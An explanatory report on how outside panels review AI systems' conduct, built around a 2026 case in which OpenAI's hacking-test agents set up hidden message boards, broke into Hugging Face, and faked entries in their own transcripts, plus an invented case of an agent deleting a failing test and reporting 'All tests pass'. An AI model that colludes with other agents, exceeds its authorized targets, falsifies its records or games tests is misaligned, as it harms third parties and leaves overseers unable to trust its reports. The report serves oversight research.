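# Reviewing an AI system's conduct through interviews and written reports: methods, standards and limits

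## What a conduct review is and what it can ask

In a conduct review, people outside the team that built an AI system examine what the system did, why it did it and what it might do next. Three researchers conducted one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after AI systems that the company was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one came from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices, reviewing what the systems had written and questioning nine of the company's researchers. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that some 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found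 a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

Conduct reviews have no settled institution or procedure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators said their field has no standards for how they deal with the companies or what their reports include. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that the rules for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. They contrast this with air crashes in the United States, where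 a federal board can compel evidence. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the break-in had done so with OpenAI's consent.

A review panel is any group outside the team that built a system, standing or appointed for one case, that examines the system's conduct and reports on it. Panels include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute when they take on this task. They also include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff had office space and company hardware at Anthropic in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups for a comparable, though not identical, arrangement. Appointed auditors may become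 more common, since six companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House in September to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Much of these bodies' work is not conduct review. METR's list of its 2026 publications includes tests of models before release and two three-week exercises in attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to watch their own agents. A capability test measures what a model can do on request, whereas a conduct review usually concerns something that nobody requested. Reviewers have many such cases to examine. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, and the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These are only the known cases, and their rate can't be calculated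 because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

### The deleted test

Suppose a company's invoicing software has one failing test, a short program that checks whether totals round to the nearest penny. An engineer tells an AI agent to repair the rounding code so that the test passes. The agent reads the code and makes two changes, neither of which helps. It then deletes the test, runs the remaining tests, and writes to the engineer, "All tests pass."

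The case is invented, but it contains most of what a panel has to handle. A model is a trained program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when someone sets it to work on a task with tools (here, the means to open, change and delete files) and lets it take many steps without a person approving each one. The transcript is the stored record of the run. It contains the engineer's instruction, the model's output, each tool call (a command the model issues to a tool) and whatever the tool returned. The deletion appears as one line among perhaps several hundred. The transcript also contains the chain of thought, the text a model writes as working before it answers or acts, if the developer has kept it. In this run, the chain of thought might include the words "test looks outdated, removing it clears the failure".

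"All tests pass" is a self-report, meaning anything a model says about its own acts, reasons, traits or likely behaviour. It is true of the remaining tests, but it misleads the engineer. If a panel asks a week later why the test disappeared and the model answers that it was obsolete, that is also a self-report, and the panel has no more reason to trust it. The panel can instead arrange a rerun, in which it restores the project to the moment after the second failed change, starts the same model from there a hundred times, and counts how often the model removes the test. It can then repeat the rerun with one change, such as an added line in the instruction that forbids changes to the tests.

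A conduct review can ask how serious the incident was. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries that the user intended, and deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Deleting the test is mild overreach compared with escaping a sealed test environment, and the cheerful message to the engineer may count as deceptive. But the word "knowingly" makes overreach hard to grade, because the test is gone whether the agent misread its instruction or understood it. A panel therefore needs some view of what the agent thought its task was even to classify the incident.

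### Three questions and the check each one needs

A panel can ask a system what it did, why it did it, and what it would do next. Each answer is a self-report, and each needs a different kind of evidence to support it.

A panel can check what the system did against records. The invoicing project will normally have a version history, a log of every change to its files, and the deletion appears there whether or not the agent admits to it. Records like this can corroborate a statement, which means supporting it from a source that does not depend on whoever made it. In the Hugging Face case, the panel had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Records from the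 victim are valuable because the victim has no motive to spare the developer. Records can also be wrong, and some of the agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, so a panel has to check the records as well as the agent's account.

It is harder to establish why the system acted, since the same act can serve different ends. In July The Decoder, following OpenAI's first account, reported that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to a hacking test. Wijk and colleagues went through the agents' chains of thought and came to a different view. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the secret strings that count as proof of success in the test. They did not think this would help them, because they had read the test's published description and believed that a scorer, the program that marks their work, would check their transcripts and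 disqualify them if they had got a string by the wrong route. So the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, a motive nobody could have inferred from the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI in fact used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the strings.

Still, a chain of thought is also text the model produced, and the reasons it gives may not have affected what the model did. If an agent says "I deleted the test because it was outdated," a panel can check whether it would have kept a test that was plainly current. The panel adds a note to the project saying that the accounts department relies on this test, then runs the model again from the same point. The stated reason gains support if the deletions stop, but it probably made no difference if they continue at the same rate.

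The panel at OpenAI could not do this with the internal research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because it could not query that model. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless offer a causal account. The test's authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into by the prescribed method, and the panel judged that an impossible task drives an agent to search widely for ways to cheat. This account is plausible and fits what the agents wrote, but it lacks an experiment that runs the same model on solvable targets alone.

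"Why" can also mean how the model came to have such habits. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's July 2026 proposal for investigations of this kind would let outsiders search the training data for similar episodes and, in its most thorough version, have parts of that data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. Questioning the model is a poor substitute for either, because a model has no memory of its training.

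Predicting what a system would do next requires observing its behaviour. A well-mannered model asked whether it would delete a test again will very likely answer that it would consult the engineer first. To find out, reviewers need to give it fifty other projects with failing tests, watch what it does, and keep watching during its ordinary work. Even this supports only a modest forecast. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure we can learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested or questioned by examiners, makes this harder. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen does think there is fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they cheat,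 are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond the task at hand. The Hugging Face panel had to leave prediction aside because its agreed terms excluded whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

### The system, its developers and the developer's report

Questioning the system is one way a panel can take statements, but it isn't required. Wijk and colleagues worked from records and conversations with staff. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and used it mainly to help read the transcripts.

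A developer's staff know things that no transcript contains, such as how the model was trained, which logs exist and who assembled the dataset the panel is examining, but they seldom witness the conduct under review. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were behind the hack. The researchers therefore had to reconstruct most of what they told the panel about the agents' conduct, and the panel had to treat their account as a reconstruction. Staff interviews are stronger evidence when the subject is the company's own work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review in which METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers and examined internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

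A developer chooses what goes into its own report. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose, and invites outsiders to review them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the document. A reviewer with only the report can find a weak inference or an unsupported claim, but can hardly discover what the company left out. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another section of the same report, METR also had extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews dealt with different subjects,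 so this disagreement can't be attributed to the extra data, but a reviewer who has seen the underlying figures is at least able to dispute them.

### How a machine differs from a human witness

Unlike a human witness, a new session of the model usually remembers nothing of the incident, because running a model does not ordinarily change it. The only record is the transcript and any notes the agent saved. Without seeing the transcript, a model asked whether it deleted a test can only guess what such a model would probably have done. If the panel shows it the transcript first, the model can offer an opinion as another reader, but that opinion cannot corroborate the transcript because it is based on it.

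The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran into the same limit. About ten hours after one of them had founded the message board, another arrived with exactly the same task. It had none of its predecessor's knowledge and had to ask for the earlier agent's notes, which it received as a file. An agent that had been present could also be wrong about what happened. The board's founder apparently believed that many other agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and did not realize that its own messages had prompted them to start.

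A panel can also put the same question to a thousand copies of an AI system. If they all answer that the test was obsolete, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand people would be, because the copies share their training and therefore their mistakes. Disagreement is more useful. If half the copies call the test obsolete and the other half write that they had run out of ideas, the panel learns that it should not rely on either answer.

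A panel can in principle return a model to the moment before the act, which is impossible with a human witness. This may be the panel's greatest advantage, but it requires the model, the transcript up to that point, and a working copy of the surroundings. For the deleted test, the surroundings are a folder of files. For the Hugging Face attack, they included hundreds of other agents and another company's live servers, which nobody may break into again for an experiment. A developer can also make the model itself unavailable. OpenAI told the panel that even its own researchers could not access the main model in the incident.

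Reviewers may also be able to read a model's chain of thought, which has no real equivalent in human testimony. Many of the agents at OpenAI wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that they seemed uninterested in falsifying their chains of thought. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A model that believes its reasoning isn't logged is probably franker there than it would be with an examiner afterwards. It is doubtful that this would hold for a model that expected an investigator to read its reasoning.

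The difference that should worry a panel most is that the developer under review trained the model being interviewed. A developer shapes how readily its model apologises, how far it gives way to a questioner and which subjects it declines to discuss, usually long before any incident and for unrelated reasons. An apology for the deleted test may therefore reflect the training and reveal nothing about the deletion. An agreeable model may even confess falsely, admitting to something it did not do or to a goal it does not have. The problem remains when the panel uses the model as an assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack, did much of the reading for the Hugging Face review, and the panel found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was summarising. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described its analysis as "very credulous" in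 The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

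## Setting the panel's mandate, independence and access

A panel's mandate sets who appoints and pays it, which questions it may answer, which dates, models and staff it may examine, and how long it has. A developer that holds all the evidence can usually dictate these terms, and a narrow mandate can rule out a finding before anyone has read a transcript. On 28 July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, the fullest statement so far of what a panel should be able to ask and see. (A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.) The next day METR and Redwood agreed much narrower terms with OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

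### Who appoints the panel and who pays

OpenAI invited the Hugging Face panel voluntarily. It paid no fee, because METR takes no payment from companies for such assessments, but it gave the reviewers free credits to run its models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the reviewers used about $400,000 worth in six days.

The credits are worth little next to METR's income. METR is funded by donations and in August announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The panel did not depend on OpenAI for income, but it could hardly have got through the records without the credits. OpenAI also controlled how fast the panel could read the records. It first set a limit of 40 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one) and had raised it to 400 million by the last visit.

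Critics of the investigation concluded that it was not independent at all. In their view, OpenAI could remove passages, end the arrangement or exclude METR from the next investigation, while taking credit for its openness. One argued that the researchers should have withdrawn publicly once they knew what they would not see. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that similar worries about developers' control over access and publication were common among researchers and evaluators by October.

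Wijk and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge in their report that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also argue that bringing in outsiders early, while the company is still investigating, is very valuable, and they found OpenAI's staff forthcoming.

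This is candid, but it concedes much of what the critics alleged. Concern about future access affected the writing of the report, and readers can't tell by how much. The panel was probably still right to accept, because if it had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. Its members reached their own conclusions, but "independent" is a strong word for a panel that relied on OpenAI for access.

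A reviewer can also have ties that do not involve payment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because it has ties to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor the executives who run them fund its work. That addresses the concern about money, but reviewers need to disclose personal connections separately.

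### Which questions

METR's proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, covers both the behaviour and its causes. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find the causes, investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They would also ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

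The agreement with OpenAI contained seven questions. Six have close counterparts in the proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

The question was reasonable, and the answer, that many of the test's tasks were impossible, is among the most useful findings in the report. But the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so a reader might easily conclude that a faulty test explains the attack. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many of them took requests on the message board as instructions. The panel recorded the remark but could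 not follow it up.

The agreement also ruled out asking whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Several researchers told the panel that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026. If so, the July episode was part of a pattern, and OpenAI would need to do more than fix one test. Safeguards were out of scope as well. OpenAI had intentionally switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking, for these tests. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they could mention this only as an aside.

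To their credit, they list the topics that METR proposed but the agreement left out. Without such a list, a reader cannot tell whether the developer refused a question or nobody thought of it.

### Which dates

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July 2026. It told the panel that it chose the opening date because a model first gained administrator rights over the shared software store that day, and the closing date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The closing date has outside support, since Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with this. The panel had no authority to check the opening date, and almost everything it read came from 7 July or later.

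These dates fit the attack on Hugging Face, but the behaviour began earlier and lasted longer. OpenAI has said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they kept compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on the machines that ran the software store. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to erase earlier parts of its transcript. They could not rule out that some did so in those last days, using their administrator rights, but they could have checked if the window had closed a week later.

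METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in September 2026, allows wider access to transcripts. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic says METR may read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred.

METR's broad request proved useful before METR had published anything. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. If METR had asked only for the records of the three known incidents, Anthropic might not have noticed the missed transcripts.

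### Which models and records

In July, METR proposed that investigators be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The Hugging Face panel could not do this with the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted that model afterwards. The company may have had good security reasons, but a developer can block general use of a model and still let a panel run it under security controls.

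A panel needs access to the model as well as the transcripts, as Anthropic's own inquiry into one incident illustrates. An internal research model broke into third-party systems, realised they were real, and stopped. A reviewer with only the transcript would probably credit the model with restraint. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack on most runs, and the company concluded that the stop may have been luck. A panel should therefore ask the developer on its first day to keep every model involved, and the environment it acted in, in working order.

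The panel's access to records was also indirect. It could not search OpenAI's systems, so it requested datasets from the company's staff and had to work out how complete they were. When the panel used Sol to read transcripts full of hacking, OpenAI's cyber classifiers at first interfered, and the company had to provide a version of Sol without them. A mandate that grants access to records is of little help without a usable way to read them when there are over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

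### Which staff

The panel asked to speak with researchers who were investigating the incident, who could explain how OpenAI had put the datasets together and give their impressions of the agents. If a panel also wants to know who approved the test's network settings, or who first saw warning signs and what they did about them, it has to interview engineers, security staff and managers. The agreement also put the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation outside the panel's scope, so the interviews could show little about how the company had responded.

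Employees also need permission to speak freely, because they normally owe their company confidentiality and will say less if they are unsure what they may disclose. Anthropic says that its employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. This is an improvement, but it doesn't oblige employees to answer, so a panel should be free to report that someone declined.

### How long

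OpenAI and the panel initially planned two days on site. The reviewers began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, but did not get the full copy of the message board until late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the panel back on 5 and 6 August. The panel's checks then suggested that the transcripts it had been using covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30 per cent, and offered a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, with a nearly complete set. During that visit the panel learned that agents had faked some of the tool calls in their transcripts. If the panel had stopped after two days, it would probably have taken the forged entries as genuine.

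Six days was still too short for Wijk and colleagues to read much of the analysis from their automated searches for large joint projects and team structures among the agents. Late in their work they came across an agent that had given up its own chance of passing the test to help the others learn about the scorer, and they could not determine how its experiment ended.

According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while narrower first inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face review is best understood as one of these first inquiries. The danger is that a quick inquiry satisfies public curiosity and no full investigation follows.

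METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks. Any extension needs both parties' consent, so Anthropic could refuse one, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR deems necessary. In late November 2026, METR's list of publications still had no report on the incidents. METR published a long assessment of Anthropic that month, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from METR's work on the hacking. The Anthropic mandate is plainly better as written, but outsiders cannot yet compare its results with those from OpenAI.

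### Embedded evaluators

A panel appointed after an incident starts late and has to negotiate access while the developer is in trouble, whereas an embedded evaluator is already working inside the company. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They may also report incidents. A reviewer with a year of such access would know which earlier episodes to ask about and whom to ask.

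The difficulty is that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies were already business partners, having announced a joint group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. Accenture earns part of its income by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude could reduce that income.

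On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the signatories' minimum conditions are that no company developing frontier AI (the most capable models) owns or governs an evaluator, and that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with such companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

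Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. The condition on payment is easier to satisfy and probably too weak. A fixed-fee contract meets it, but a firm that hopes for renewal still has a reason to please its client. METR is more financially independent because it planned to take part using its own funds. According to CNA, its staff at Anthropic may also publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But even generous access may leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project, lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

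Embedding also creates a non-financial conflict of interest. Faculty's work will include testing Anthropic's safeguards. If one it has tested later fails, Faculty will have an interest in how the inquiry explains the failure. METR has already come close to this position. It published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before Sol agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents, so the conflict was slight, but it would have been serious if Sol had been the main model.

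Having more than one evaluator would help because, after an incident, the embedded group could supply history and point to the relevant records, while people who had never worked on the system could reach the findings. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and its deal with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

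### What the law requires

The reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, as is the White House pledge on outside auditors. NDTV notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different uses, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. They are for checking compliance and investigating risks on a European scale, so they don't automatically entitle a panel to interview staff about a particular incident.

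In the United States, bills on outside auditing have come before the legislatures of Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405). A panel should find out which rules, if any, bind its developer before it starts negotiating, because it can enforce a legal right to records even if the developer withdraws its voluntary cooperation.

### A checklist for judging a mandate

A reader can put the following questions to any published review.

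- What would the reviewers lose if the developer disliked their report? Future access and free computing count as well as fees, and the reviewers should state the amounts.
- Have the reviewers tested the same system before, or advised on it? If so, their account of why earlier tests missed the problem needs a second opinion.
- Who proposed each question, and have the reviewers listed those that the developer refused?
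- Could the panel examine training? If not, any cause it names may be only one of several.
- Do the dates run from the first known instance of the behaviour to the last? If they don't, a statement that the panel found no other cases applies only to the period it examined.
- Could the panel run every model involved? Where it could not, its explanations of why the model acted are hypotheses, however well they fit the transcripts.
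- Did the panel choose its own witnesses, and could they discuss confidential matters?
- Who could extend the work? After a short visit, the reviewers should say which material they did not have time to read.
- What could the developer remove before publication, and did the reviewers have the right to disclose that it had done so?

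## Collecting the records and checking that they are complete

A panel should secure the records before it questions anyone, because it can only check an answer against evidence that predates it. Suppose the reviewers of the deleted invoicing test first ask the model what happened, and it answers that the test was obsolete. If they then ask the company for files about obsolete tests, they will get records that fit the answer and may never see the two failed repairs that came before the deletion. If they already hold the full version history, the answer cannot influence what they see. When they receive each file, they should also compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone later edits the file.

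Good records also keep a panel from asking about things that never happened. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, to mean a stage in one of their joint projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had far more transcripts. If they had asked a model before then what the agents did in phase one, it might well have agreeably described a phase that did not exist.

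Someone has to preserve the records first, often while engineers are trying to repair the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its responders spent the first hours of 20 July disabling 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removing 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised. These were sensible steps, but wiping a machine destroys any logs on it that no one has copied. The panel's copy of the message board dates from the same day.

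The panel saw none of the board's messages from before 6 July. OpenAI told the panel that it had switched to a fresh copy of the software store that day, which erased the messages on the earlier board. But the OpenAI report also says that the company preserved the old store's disk when it took the store offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true, because starting an empty store need not destroy the old disk. If the June messages survive on that disk, a later panel should ask for them.

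### Kinds of record and who controls them

The Hugging Face attack left records in at least six forms, and OpenAI controlled most of them.

| Record | What it contains | Who controls it | Could the agents have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Instructions, output, tool calls and results | The developer | Yes, they altered some tool results |
| Chains of thought | Text the model wrote before acting | The developer, if it keeps them | The panel found no sign that they did |
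| Messages between agents | Requests, assignments, shared files | The developer, which ran the software store | Possibly, once they had administrator rights |
| Server and security logs | Connections, logins, new accounts, alerts | The developer's security staff | Possibly, on machines they had taken over |
| Logs at outside services | Use of accounts and rented machines | The service or its customer | Possibly, where they had control of a machine |
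| The victim's logs | Activity on the victim's systems | Hugging Face | Possibly, on the machines they had broken into |

Security logs can reveal episodes that the panel's transcripts don't cover. For example, a panel that reads only transcripts from July would miss earlier activity at OpenAI. A monitoring tool there raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI reports that responders traced it to agents in the same hacking test, which were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI's shorter account, an internal team had already noticed message-board activity in late May.

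The logs of the victim, Hugging Face, gave the strongest corroboration in the case. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside account. The two companies had gathered their evidence separately, and it agreed on all three details.

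But a victim can only log what reaches its systems. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's technical reconstruction, suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. Adrien Carreira, a co-author of the reconstruction, told the magazine that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, who had the chains of thought, found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Hugging Face could see that the agents moved cautiously, but the evidence of what they thought they were allowed to do was on OpenAI's servers.

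A victim's account can also change as the victim examines more logs. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, while its reconstruction of 27 July added a detailed timeline and counts of actions. He also points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs under review does not prove that nothing left the company. A panel should therefore ask which logs the victim had reviewed for each statement.

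### How the selection rule shapes the findings

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the hacking test, so the panel could read only a selection of the transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or internal systems, the vulnerabilities the agents used, or the location of the message board.

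Selecting transcripts that contain signs of an attack helps security staff reconstruct a break-in, but it can badly mislead a conduct review. Nearly every agent in the set will look like an attacker, and reviewers can't tell how many others read the same messages and stayed out. In the final count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents on the board took part, or 58 per cent. The figure would be 100 per cent in a set that contained only participants. Selecting this way also favours records from the last stage of events. It is less likely to pick up an agent that spent two days on the cheating projects that led to the attack but stopped before anyone mentioned Hugging Face.

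For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one the panel had proposed. It searched all runs of the hacking test between 7 and 13 July for the name of the board's location followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the panel had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

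The new rule selects agents that had contact with the board, whatever they did afterwards, so the panel could calculate what share of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. The panel could also trace almost any message to its author, which made it more confident that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent.

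Most of the agents OpenAI launched are not in this set. The 90 per cent figure describes agents that had already found an unauthorised message board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, so it does not describe the model's ordinary work. The search could also miss agents that communicated only by other means. Some agents had used a different board in the same software store about five hours before the main one began, and others exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully.

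The panel had to make a similar choice about the board itself. The full copy contained about 20 million entries, and only 1.2 million began with "zz". Most of those were fragments of files. After reassembling them, the panel counted roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. It only sampled the other 18.8 million entries, with help from an OpenAI researcher, and concluded that they were not messages. Over 90 per cent of them seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks, which made them evidence of misconduct, though they were of little use for studying how the agents communicated.

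A panel should propose its own rule for selecting records at the start, based on which agents had the opportunity to misbehave. For the invoicing case, this means requesting every run in which a test failed, including those in which the agent fixed the code properly. A random sample of other runs would show whether the rule misses anything. When the panel proposed a broader set on 3 August, OpenAI thought collecting it would take too long, but delivered a nearly complete set twelve days later.

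### Estimating what is missing

The panel checked the transcripts for gaps by comparing them with the message board. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. If that action could not be found, part of the record would be missing.

During the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the panel found the author of only three among its 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched again for who wrote the same 15 messages and found six matches. Its estimate of roughly 30 per cent came from a larger sample, which contained about 300 messages clearly about the attack. OpenAI traced 25 per cent of them, and its search had missed some matches. Six matches in 15 are compatible with a true share from about 16 to 68 per cent, whereas 25 per cent of 300 narrows the range to about 20 to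 30 per cent. The increase from three matches to six also shows that the tracing itself is subject to error.

The panel repeated the test on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. It traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. For six more, it believed it had found the agent but could not find the action, and it could not trace the remaining message at all. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion.)

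Some of the gaps have known causes. Agents had posted three of the messages between half an hour and three and a half hours after their transcripts ended, so those transcripts had probably been cut short. Two more messages came from a period that was lost from the record when an agent's container, the closed environment in which it runs, reset to an earlier state. The reset also erased the agent's memory of that period, and the agent remarked in its chain of thought on seeing messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

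Wijk and colleagues estimate from these results that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They put the share captured in the transcripts lower, at a bit over 90 per cent, because many of those agents' transcripts have pieces missing.

A sample of 100 messages gives only a rough estimate of the share whose author is missing from the set. If a fraction *p* of all messages has no author in the set, the chance that 100 randomly chosen messages all have one is (1 − *p*)^100. When *p* is 3 per cent, this is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. So even if the panel had traced all 100 messages, it could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the missing share was below about 3 per cent. When every message in a sample is traced, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a panel needs about 300 messages without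 a miss to lower it to 1 per cent. If five messages in 100 have no match, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is roughly 2 to 11 per cent.

The panel could not trace one message, so up to about 5 per cent could be missing, and this sample alone does not quite justify "well over 95 per cent". Seven messages lacked an exact action, which puts the share the transcripts captured between about 86 and 97 per cent, so "a bit over 90 per cent" is a fair summary. The panel also used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity. Its calculation first gave 7.5 per cent, which the panel considered too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers cannot judge the correction.

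The test has limits that a larger sample would not remove. An agent that read the board and acted on it without posting anything has no messages to trace. Messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board could not enter the sample. A small missing share can also be a lot of material, since 3 per cent of 63,000 messages is almost 1,900. The records are therefore much better evidence of what most agents did than evidence that no agent did a particular thing. For example, the panel found no agent that tried to alert a human, but a single attempt could easily be in the missing tenth.

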